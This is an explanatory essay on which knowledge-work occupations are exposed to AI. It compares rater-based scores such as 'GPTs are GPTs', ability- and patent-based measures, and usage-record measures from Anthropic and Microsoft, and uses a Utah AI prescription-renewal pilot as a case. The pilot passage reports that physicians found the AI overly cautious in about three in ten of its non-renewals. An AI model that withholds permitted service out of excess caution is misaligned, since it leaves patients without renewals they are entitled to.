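# Which Knowledge Work Is Most Exposed to AI, and How the Choice of Domain Shapes Competition Among AI Tools

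## Tasks, occupations and what "exposure" means

Knowledge work is paid work in which people mainly handle information. They write, calculate, analyse, advise and keep records, and they produce documents, decisions or code. The category has no official boundary. The labour economist Gad Levanon, quoted by Axios in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), counts banks, insurers, software, media, consulting, accounting, legal services and many corporate back offices as the white-collar core of the economy, and that list works well enough as a definition. Other professions involve some knowledge work, as when doctors write notes and prescriptions in addition to stitching wounds and doing other physical work.

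Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and then write text or computer code on request. They can already do some knowledge work and speed up much more, but the effect varies widely between occupations. Economists and the companies that build AI tools both want to know where it is largest. Each company has to pick a kind of work to build for, and that choice affects which customers, rules and rivals it faces.

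Researchers say an occupation is exposed to AI to the degree that AI could speed up or do its tasks. A high exposure score doesn't mean that the job is about to disappear, though many readers take it that way because the word suggests a hazard, as in exposure to asbestos. Some highly exposed jobs may shrink and others may grow because their product gets cheaper, and the score alone doesn't show which will happen.

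### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether AI can do each one, because it may be able to do some but not others. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use teaching as an example in a March 2026 study. They note that AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this task-based view its standard form in 2003, in a study of computers. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at tasks that require problem-solving or dealing with other people.

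On this view, a new technology usually changes what people do in a job before it changes how many people hold it. Dillender and Forsythe (2019) found this pattern in online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm adopted new software for a given job title, it asked applicants for more skills and added tasks that had belonged to higher-skill office work. But a one-standard-deviation rise in the use of this technology also cut employment in these occupations by about one percentage point.

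Most studies of AI exposure in the United States take their list of tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in version 30.2, from February 2026. Each pair is one task as performed in one occupation. People who hold the job rate how relevant and important each task is, and how often they do it, from once a year or less to hourly or more. According to O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), a task is "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale, and "supplemental" otherwise. The O\*NET centre has since issued version 31.0, with 18,838 task statements, so totals differ slightly between studies.

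For one occupation the list is short enough to read whole. O\*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* gives 14 tasks, which in shortened form are:

- prepare affidavits and legal correspondence, and keep the files in order
- draft, edit or review legal documents such as briefs, wills and contracts
- investigate the facts and the law of a case
- prepare for trial, for instance by organising exhibits
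- meet clients and other professionals to discuss cases
- gather and analyse statutes, decisions and legal articles
- file pleadings with court clerks
- direct and coordinate the law office's activity, including the delivery of subpoenas
- call upon witnesses to testify
- arbitrate disputes and help with real estate closings
- appraise and inventory property for estate planning
- keep the law library up to date
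- manage attorneys' calendars and schedule meetings
- request, review and summarise records for a case

A language model can help with drafting, research and summaries, but it is little use for inventorying the furniture in a dead client's house. Managing a calendar is an intermediate case, because the model can do it only if somebody has connected it to the calendar. Tasks like calendar management account for a surprising share of the disagreement among exposure measures.

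The statements are terse, which causes problems for researchers who use them to classify jobs. The economist Alan Blinder ran into this when he searched the database for jobs that require meeting people face to face. One O\*NET category, communicating with people outside the organisation, looked promising, but it also covers letters, telephone calls and email, so it ranks as important for editors and telemarketers. A person reading the entry would know that telemarketers work by phone, but a formula that uses only the ranking can't distinguish phone calls from meetings.

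The list's other weakness is that it describes work as it exists. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in *New Frontiers*, compared eight decades of job titles in the US Census and estimated that most present-day employment is in job tasks that have appeared since 1940. Scoring the tasks of 1940 for exposure to the computer would therefore have missed most of the work people now do. The O\*NET staff collect "emerging tasks", but the current release has only 338.

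### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure is not "displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages". Adoption means that people or firms use AI for a task, either through automation, where the AI does the task with little human involvement, or through augmentation, where it helps a person who stays involved. Displacement means that workers lose their jobs, or that firms stop hiring for them, because AI does the work. Exposure does not guarantee adoption, and even automation does not guarantee displacement.

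Prescription refills show how far a task's theoretical exposure to AI can be from its observed use. O\*NET lists authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as a task for medical assistants. Unlike changing dressings or collecting blood samples, which are also on the list, this task is nearly all information handling. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 scoring of tasks remains the standard, gave it their top mark, meaning that a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes. But Massenkoff and McCrory reported in March 2026 that they had not observed Claude performing it. Their records cover only Anthropic's own product, so people may have used other AI tools for the task. Still, there is good reason to expect little use anywhere, because state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the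 Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford publication, describes a pilot that the state announced in January 2026. Utah agreed not to enforce its law on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, a company with an AI system for renewing prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The pilot covers about 190 drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed to the patient. The system gathers information from the patient, checks for drug interactions, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

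For now, AI has been adopted for this task without displacing physicians. They still review the system's work in the pilot's first phase, although the company says the AI does all of the work they review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system did not recommend renewal in the other 28%, and the physicians considered it overly cautious in about three in ten of those cases. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the results come from a company with a commercial interest in them. The state has begun an independent review.

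In the second phase the company will check only 10% of cases. The software will then have moved from augmenting this task to automating it, even if the model has not improved. Doctors or their assistants will lose work if most of the automated renewals replace calls to the clinic. But Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem of patients not taking their medicines to difficulty getting the prescription. If he is right, many of the renewals would not otherwise have happened, and nobody loses the work of writing them.

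Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live, and in April called for its immediate suspension. Still, by October the state had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. The task was as exposed in 2023 as it is now, but Utah has since become willing to let a company try it.

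### The offshoring forecast

Economists faced a similar question in the 2000s, when people worried that cheap telecommunications would send American office work to India and elsewhere. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked 817 occupations by how easily the work could move abroad. Jobs that had to be done at a particular place in the United States, or in front of the customer, scored low. Data entry and computer programming scored 100. Blinder concluded that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were or would become "potentially offshorable" within a decade or two. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, used a household survey to compare measures based on workers' own answers and on professional coders' judgments, and found that roughly a quarter of jobs were offshorable by every measure.

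About a decade later, *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) matched Blinder's scores to job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. The occupations most at risk had grown neither faster nor slower than the safest ones. In Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, most of the vulnerable jobs kept up healthy employment growth. Ozimek worked at the time for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that profits when firms hire remotely, which is a reason to be cautious about the report's enthusiasm for remote work. Its comparison, however, uses government survey data that others can check.

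The missing correlation does not prove that offshoring cost no jobs, but it does mean that an occupation's score would not have helped predict its growth. Blinder's 2007 paper explicitly declines to estimate how many jobs would be offshored, and adds that only a fraction of the offshorable ones would be. But Blinder also thought the shift might amount to a new industrial revolution, and people remembered the estimate that a quarter of all jobs were offshorable.

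Blinder had still correctly identified the jobs that communications technology could change. Ozimek found that the share of people working from home rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Firms had largely used the technology to let Americans work from home, which few people studying offshoring had considered. An AI exposure score could similarly identify the right tasks but mislead readers about what will happen to the jobs.

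The mild outcome of the offshoring scare doesn't guarantee a mild outcome for AI. Offshoring still required a person at the other end, with a wage, a time zone and a manager, whereas AI has none of these and improves from month to month. The scare is still a reason to be modest about prediction methods. Massenkoff and McCrory add that the government's occupational forecasts are usually right about direction but have predicted little more than extending past trends in a straight line would. They also note that economists studying industrial robots still reach opposite conclusions about the robots' effect on employment.

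The best-known forecast of automation itself came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They scored whole occupations instead of tasks, and total US employment has grown since.

### Who sells the tools, and why a field is a market

Three kinds of companies sell AI to professionals. Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general models and sell access to them. Application companies, such as Doctronic with its prescription renewals, sell products for a particular kind of work, usually built on a model developer's model. Incumbent vendors supply the software or data that a profession relied on before AI tools arrived. O\*NET's paralegal entry, for example, lists Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, and LexisNexis among the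 software paralegals use. Both are searchable libraries of law that a new legal tool must either draw on or replace. These categories can overlap, since a model developer can sell directly to law firms and an incumbent vendor can add a language model to its library.

A field of work is a market because the people in it do similar tasks on similar documents, under the same rules, for similar employers. A tool that helps one law firm review contracts has a fair chance of being useful to another, but almost no chance of being useful to a hospital. The United States had 376,200 paralegals and legal assistants in 2024, at a median wage of $61,010. Multiplying these figures puts their total wages at roughly $23 billion a year, though the estimate uses a median rather than an average. A tool that saved a tenth of their hours would free time worth about $2 billion a year to employers, and the seller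 might be able to charge for part of that.

Wages overstate the market for AI tools, because much of the work in any occupation is the kind AI can't do, such as questioning witnesses or moving furniture. Wages also don't reflect how hard a market is to enter. In law, a newcomer competes with Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which already have the documents and the subscribers. Doctronic first had to get past a statute, which it did by persuading Utah's Office of AI Policy, an agency most software companies will never deal with.

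## Scoring tasks by what a language model could speed up

Comparing a paralegal's exposure with a software developer's requires a score for each task on O\*NET's list. Most researchers take their scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. *GPTs are GPTs* argues that GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, are also general-purpose technologies, as the steam engine was. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells those models and benefits if people think they are widely useful. The fourth, Daniel Rock, worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

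"GPTs are GPTs" scores each of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations by whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half with no loss of quality.

### The four labels

Before choosing a label, raters had to picture a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software and the model. The quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice, or wouldn't care, that a model had helped. The instructions described the model as OpenAI's most powerful, but it could take in and produce only text, could handle only about 2,000 words of context, and had no information about the past year unless somebody pasted it in.

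| Label | When it applies | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human contact | An inspector adjusting, cleaning or repairing faulty products |
| E1 | A chat window with the model is enough to halve the time | A computer scientist applying theory to new uses of computers |
| E2 | The model alone is not enough, but one can easily imagine software built on it that would be | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
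| E3 | The model would also have to view, caption or create images | Reading text from PDFs |

The E3 label was meant to make the raters' job easier. All of the paper's analyses combine it with E2, so in practice there are three grades.

"GPTs are GPTs" calls its threshold of a 50% time saving somewhat arbitrary. The threshold was chosen to be easy for raters to apply, and it was set high because real savings were expected to fall short of the estimates. In the paper's own trial labelling, a task usually passed if the model could do its core or nearly all of it. With a single threshold, a model that would save 45% of the time gets no credit, while models that would save 50% and 95% get the same credit.

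The line between E1 and E2 is harder to draw. The instructions rate an allergist's task of prescribing medicines E2 because a person still has to make the final decision. Yet the refill task for medical assistants, which Utah has let Doctronic's software take on, got E1. An allergist has to choose the drug, which explains part of the difference, but authorising a refill takes some judgement too.

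E2 is the most relevant label for people who build AI tools, because an E2 task requires someone to build a product, while an E1 task needs only a subscription to a model developer's chatbot. The instructions to raters give hypothetical examples of E2 products: one suggests live replies to customer service agents, one gathers all previous cases in an area of law and writes research memos, and one grades a class's essays against a teacher's rubric. Application companies could also have used these 2023 examples as product ideas.

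### People and GPT-4 as raters

The authors collected two sets of labels, one from people and one from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

The human raters mostly labelled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", general actions that many occupations share, and the researchers then applied these labels to the tasks. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves. Contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest, along with some of the tasks. Labelling activities saved a lot of work, but the contractors mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who emails confirmations. The researchers collected extra labels where disagreements were large. They also acknowledge that their raters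 knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and so were often judging work they had never done.

GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The researchers had adjusted the wording of its instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels, so some of the agreement between GPT-4's ratings and the human labels is by design.

People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task deserved E1, but both gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks. Two raters who assigned E1 at random at that rate would still agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels, which accounts for this, was only 0.22. On whether a task was exposed at all, with E1 and E2 counted together, they agreed 82.1% of the time and the correlation was 0.65. So the raters mostly agreed on which tasks AI could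 help with, but showed little agreement beyond chance on whether a chat window would be enough.

GPT-4's own grades also varied. Under two slightly different sets of instructions, it chose the same one of the three grades 76% of the time.

People and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble scoring tasks where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help, such as meetings. They also had trouble with tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement, such as counselling, and tasks that older software already does, such as restaurant bookings. Many of the errors should cancel out when averaged over the 20 or so tasks in an occupation, and the two sets of scores do agree much better at that level. They still differ for some jobs. Animal scientists, for example, score 0.78 in people's ratings and 0.50 in GPT-4's.

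### From labels to a score

To get a score for an occupation, the authors give each task a mark, which is 1 for E1, 0.5 for E2 and 0 for E0, and take a weighted average:

$$\beta = \sum_{t} w_t\, e_t, \qquad e_t \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

Here $e_t$ is the mark for task $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight of that task in the job. If E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of tasks with those labels, the same sum is

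$$\text{score} = \text{E1} + \delta \times \text{E2}$$

where δ is the credit for tasks that depend on extra software. The authors report three totals. The first, α, sets δ at 0 and counts only what the model can speed up alone. The second, β, sets it at 0.5, on the reasoning that somebody still has to invest in the software. The third, ζ (zeta), sets it at 1 and treats the software as if it already existed. Most later work uses β. The choice of δ can reorder occupations as well as shift their scores.

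Suppose a job has 50% of its time in E1 tasks, 30% in E2 tasks and 20% in E0 tasks. Then

$$\beta = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.65$$

The same job has an α of 0.5 and a ζ of 0.8.

An E1 rating means that the time a task takes would fall by at least half, so AI would free at least 25% of this worker's hours through the E1 tasks. If someone built the software for the E2 tasks, these would free at least another 15%, for a total of 40% or more. The score of 0.65 is therefore not the share of the working week that AI would save. It is also lower than the share of tasks exposed, which is 80%, because β counts each E2 task as half a task. Researchers who use β often describe it as a share of tasks, which is accurate only for jobs with no E2 tasks.

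The example also uses hours, which the published scores don't. Instead, the paper gives O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and some of its tables weight all tasks equally. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which five are E1, three E2 and two E0, scores 0.65 even if the two E0 tasks fill most of the day. Using O\*NET's importance ratings as weights barely changed the results, but the paper acknowledges that ignoring importance gives some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

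The scores are also coarse because each task can get only one of three marks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the average score for each of 923 occupations, and more than sixty score exactly 0.500, including paralegals, economists, hotel desk clerks, graphic designers and shipping clerks. A score of exactly 0.500 most likely means that the rater gave E2 to every task, and GPT-4 gave that label to much office work. β therefore wouldn't help a company choose between building for paralegals and building for hotel clerks.

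### What the scores show

The 2023 results depend heavily on δ.

| | Model alone (α) | Software at half credit (β) | Software at full credit (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task score, human raters | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Average task score, GPT-4 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Workers in occupations with half or more of their tasks exposed | 3% | 19% | up to 49% |

About 15% of tasks in the US economy would take half the time or less with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% would with software built around it. In the 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, including such software raises the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected from 1.8% to just over 46%. Most of the exposure in these studies therefore comes from software that did not yet exist, and raters had to judge how easily they could imagine it.

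Another headline figure is that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed. That threshold is low, and a job could meet it because the holder writes an occasional report.

The highest-ranked occupations depend on who did the rating. On β, human raters ranked survey researchers first (84%), followed by writers and authors, interpreters and translators, and public relations specialists. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first (100%), followed by blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. Most of these jobs involve producing text, code or symbols. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics, slaughterers and professional athletes, had no exposed tasks on any measure.

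Frank and colleagues compared groups of occupations by averaging β over the detailed occupations in each group, using figures that match GPT-4's ratings. They weighted every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

| Occupational group | Average β |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.741 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.602 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.524 |
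| Legal | 0.485 |
| Management | 0.463 |
| Education and library | 0.433 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.341 |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.217 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.069 |

A group average can hide differences between occupations. In law, accounting and medicine, support staff score higher than the professionals they work for, because more of their tasks consist of handling documents and fewer involve advising clients, appearing in court or examining patients. Legal secretaries score 0.679, paralegals 0.500 and lawyers 0.432. Bookkeeping clerks score 0.783 and accountants 0.550. Medical secretaries score 0.688 and family doctors 0.423. People who describe law or medicine as exposed usually have in mind the lawyers or doctors, who score lower than their support staff.

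Across the economy as a whole, by contrast, better-paid jobs tend to score higher. Frank and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.42 between the score and the logarithm of average pay, though they note that the most exposed occupations earn middling wages. Eloundou and colleagues found that scores also tend to rise with the education and training a job needs. O\*NET sorts jobs into five zones by this preparation, and the average human-rated β rises from 0.06 in the first zone to 0.47 in the fourth, where most jobs need a bachelor's degree. It then falls to 0.43 in the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists.

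Jobs that rely on programming and writing tend to score high, while jobs that rely on science and critical thinking tend to score low. The low scores reflect what raters believed about language models in early 2023, and I don't expect them to hold up well for the models of 2026.

### An early-2023 measure in 2026

When the raters did their work, the available models belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, though the authors had also seen what GPT-4 could do. Several limits in the instructions no longer apply. Raters were told to label summarising documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up current facts on the internet as E2, because each needed extra software, but an ordinary chatbot can now do both. If raters applied the same wording today, many E2 tasks would become E1, and the average β would rise towards the old ζ. Some E0 tasks would probably move as well, though not those that require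 manual work.

Frank and colleagues still used the old scores in an October 2026 study of unemployment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also used them in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, which sorts 831 occupations into four bands from low to very high. The scores are one of its five sources. BLS takes six versions of the score, three from human ratings and three from GPT-4's, converts each to a percentile rank and uses the median. It then combines the median with two other theoretical measures and two based on records of AI use. BLS warns that the theoretical measures reflect AI as it stood in mid-2023 at the latest.

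Using an old measure is defensible in some studies. A researcher who wants to know whether exposed jobs changed after 2022 needs a score that those changes could not have influenced, and ratings from early 2023 more or less meet that condition. But this reason doesn't justify using those ratings to judge what AI can speed up now.

Ranking occupations also reduces the error from outdated scores. If AI has improved at most office tasks, the scores are all too low, but the order may have changed less than the levels. BLS bases its bands on that order, so they measure only how exposed occupations are relative to one another.

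### Two earlier designs

Researchers had been scoring occupations for AI before ChatGPT, and two of the designs differ enough from β to be worth describing.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans score occupations by the human abilities they require instead of by their tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes the 2021 version of their measure. It starts with ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, including reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games. Felten, Raj and Seamans surveyed 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each application, 200 people judged whether it could be used for each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as understanding speech. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how important and prevalent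 each one is in the job, and rescaled so that the average occupation scores 0.

This design is easy to update, because a new application needs only a new set of answers about 52 abilities. Its weakness is that a job can rely heavily on an ability, such as understanding speech, without containing any task that AI would do faster. The survey also measures only whether an application is related to an ability. It sets no threshold for time saved and does not account for work that has to happen face to face. Steele and Cruz note that the measure gives verbal and explanatory abilities high exposure, so lawyers and teachers rank near the top.

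Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) produced a version for language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* The most exposed occupations included telemarketers and university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. The most exposed industries were legal services and securities. Telemarketers also score high on β, at 0.792, but history teachers score 0.480, close to the middle of the knowledge-work occupations.

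In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford, measured the overlap between the text of patents and the text of job tasks, without asking for anyone's opinion. His program takes verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looks for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. For example, a hypothetical patent for a "method for detecting leaks" would yield the pair "detect, leak", which would raise the exposure of occupations whose tasks include detecting leaks or similar faults. The program groups related nouns, so the words need not match exactly. Occupations score high when many of their tasks resemble many patents.

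Unlike the others, Webb could also test his method on the past. He applied it to patents for software and for industrial robots, and found that the occupations it marked as highly exposed had lost employment and wages over the relevant periods. This is better evidence than a rater's guess for identifying work a machine will take over, but it does not show that the method works for language models. In the 2019 results, robots mainly affected low-wage jobs, software middle-wage jobs and AI high-wage ones. But patents record what companies choose to patent, and Steele and Cruz point out that this favours inventions involving hardware over tasks that a general model can do without a new invention.

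The three designs can rank the same occupation very differently. Water and wastewater treatment operators rank first on Webb's measure among the occupations Steele and Cruz compared, but their β score of 0.125 is in the bottom quarter of the 923 occupations. O\*NET lists only eight tasks for them, and the scores for those tasks total one point. Machine learning that controls a treatment plant is something an engineering firm might patent, but a chatbot is little help with physical tasks such as opening a valve.

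Genetic counsellors, who advise patients about inherited disease, come first on Felten's 2021 measure but score 0.500 on β, behind about 190 other occupations. Their work is almost all reading, listening and explaining, so they get nearly full exposure on Felten's measure, which is based on abilities. Eloundou and colleagues' instructions were to rate tasks E0 if they involve a high degree of human interaction and E2 if a person has to make the final decision, and much of a genetic counsellor's work is of one kind or the other.

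## Measuring exposure from records of actual AI use

The 2023 scores record what raters thought a language model could speed up. Companies that run chatbots can instead count what people ask the chatbots to do. Since 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have published studies that sort these requests by type of work. An exposure score built from such records measures observed exposure, which covers only the tasks in an occupation that people already do with a particular company's AI, rather than all the tasks AI could do.

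### How a conversation becomes a task

These studies cover hundreds of thousands of conversations or more, many of them private, so the companies have a language model do the sorting. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, ran Google's version on 14.7 million interactions with Gemini, Google's model, from two weeks in April 2026. It has five steps:

1. Filters strip out contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information.
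2. A classifier separates work from everything else.
3. Gemini summarises each conversation, keeping only what helps to identify the task, and the system discards the full text.
4. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and deletes any cluster with fewer than ten users.
5. Gemini labels each remaining cluster and matches it to an occupation and one of its O\*NET tasks.

The researchers therefore see only how many conversations fall under a task such as drafting contracts, not that somebody wanted help with a clause in a lease. Anthropic also sorts conversations by cluster, and Anthropic (2026) adds standard questions that Claude answers about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work, study or personal life.

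The sorting is only moderately accurate. Microsoft's researchers had people label 195 conversations and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between the model and people. So the model did somewhat worse than a second person would have, but people also disagreed a lot, because O\*NET's categories overlap. These errors matter less for a broad group such as legal work than for a single occupation, and Iscenko and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures.

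### Anthropic's formula

The best-known score of this type comes from Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They start from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's running series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude, and take the data for August and November 2025. Mouchel and colleagues restate the score for a task $i$ as

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[u_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times a_i$$

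Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first condition is that the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of roughly four million. The second is that the 2023 raters thought a language model could halve the task's time, alone or with extra software. The last term, $a_i$, runs from 0.5 if people use Claude only as a helper (augmentation) to 1 if they hand the task over (automation).

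An occupation's observed exposure is then the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time $w_i$ that each task takes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

O\*NET doesn't publish hours, so Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate the time shares.

Take an invented legal job with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Work uses | β | $a$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
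| Drafting documents | 40% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Researching cases | 20% | 600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Managing calendars | 10% | 60 | 0.5 | n/a | 0 |
| Meeting clients | 30% | 300 | 0 | n/a | 0 |

Its observed exposure is 0.46, or 46%, although 70% of the working time goes to tasks that the raters thought feasible. Calendars drop out because too few people used Claude for them. Meetings drop out, despite 300 recorded uses, because the raters gave them a β of 0. Once a task has passed the test, its β no longer affects how much it contributes. Case research contributes only 0.10 because people stay involved in it, and would contribute 0.20 with the same β if they handed it over completely.

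The drug-refill task from the first section passes the feasibility test but scores 0, because it doesn't appear in Claude's records. The law is the obvious obstacle. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that use can also lag behind feasibility because of the models' limits, the need for particular software, and the need for a person to check the result.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that several steps in the formula are judgement calls. For example, they could have set a different minimum number of uses, or given augmentation more or less than half credit. They report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes under many such alternatives. The exposure levels, which most people quote, do change.

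### What Claude's records show

Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative work. Claude covered 33% of all tasks in computer and mathematical occupations.

Both feasibility figures are well above the average β for the same groups in the last section. Massenkoff and McCrory weight tasks by time and occupations by employment, which explains some of the difference. The rest is probably because the feasibility figures fully count tasks that need extra software.

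Augmentation gets half credit in the 33% figure, so a group whose workers used Claude as a helper on every task would score only 50%. Part of the gap between 94% and 33% is therefore work that people already do with Claude but haven't handed over to it.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, mostly because of requests that companies' own software sends to Claude. Data entry keyers, whose main task is to read documents and type in what they contain, score 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

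Tasks that the 2023 raters gave a β of 1 account for 68% of Claude use. Those with a β of 0 account for just 3%, although they make up roughly half of all tasks. The raters were evidently good at picking out tasks that people would not bring to a chatbot, but much worse at identifying which feasible tasks people would bring. Mouchel and colleagues matched Anthropic's scores to the O\*NET list and found that only 7.6% of tasks had a score above zero.

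Massenkoff and McCrory also checked their measure against BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every ten additional points of observed exposure, BLS projects that an occupation's growth will be 0.6 points lower, while β alone has no such relationship with the projections. This is mild support for their measure at best. Because the projections add little to past trends, the match may only mean that people use Claude most in jobs that were already growing slowly.

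### Microsoft's Copilot measure

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Microsoft at the time, built a score in *Working with AI* from 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and users had rated the other half with a thumbs up or down.

Tomlinson and colleagues match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as responding to customer inquiries, which many occupations share, whereas Anthropic matches it to a task in a particular occupation. They also classify each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the AI did. For example, someone who asks how to fix a printer is trying to repair equipment, while the AI is explaining a technical matter. The two classifications had no activities in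 common in 40% of conversations.

For each side of the conversation, an occupation's score is

$$\sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.05\%]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_j$$

where $f_j$ is the activity's share of Copilot use, $c_j$ is how often the AI completed the user's task, $s_j$ is how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_j$ is the activity's importance in the job. Suppose an activity makes up 20% of a job, Copilot completes it 80% of the time, and it handles a moderate part or more in half of the conversations. The activity then adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. The final score is the average of the user's side and the AI's side.

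Unlike Anthropic's formula, this one includes an estimate of whether the AI succeeded and doesn't use the 2023 ratings. It doesn't give extra weight to automation, and Tomlinson and colleagues warn against assuming that jobs will shrink where the AI's side scores high. A language model estimates success, though its judgements closely track users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

The results favour people who communicate for a living. Interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians, and sales and customer service representatives are among the occupations at the top. Averages for groups of similar occupations show how far the order departs from Anthropic's:

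| Group of occupations | Copilot score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Sales representatives, services | 0.35 |
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 |
| Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Legal support workers | 0.06 |

Computer workers come just behind hotel porters and concierges. That ranking is plausible because concierges spend much of the day giving people information, which people also get from chatbots. The scores measure how closely a job's activities resemble what people successfully do with Copilot, not how many concierges use it. The low score for legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, is harder to believe. It implies that few of the activities O\*NET lists for them were common in Copilot conversations, but law firms are unlikely to do their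 document work in a free chatbot attached to a search engine.

Tomlinson and colleagues found that their scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings but only 0.13 with pay. The variety of use also grew quickly, with the number of activities that made up three quarters of what users wanted rising from 20 in the first month to 28 by the ninth.

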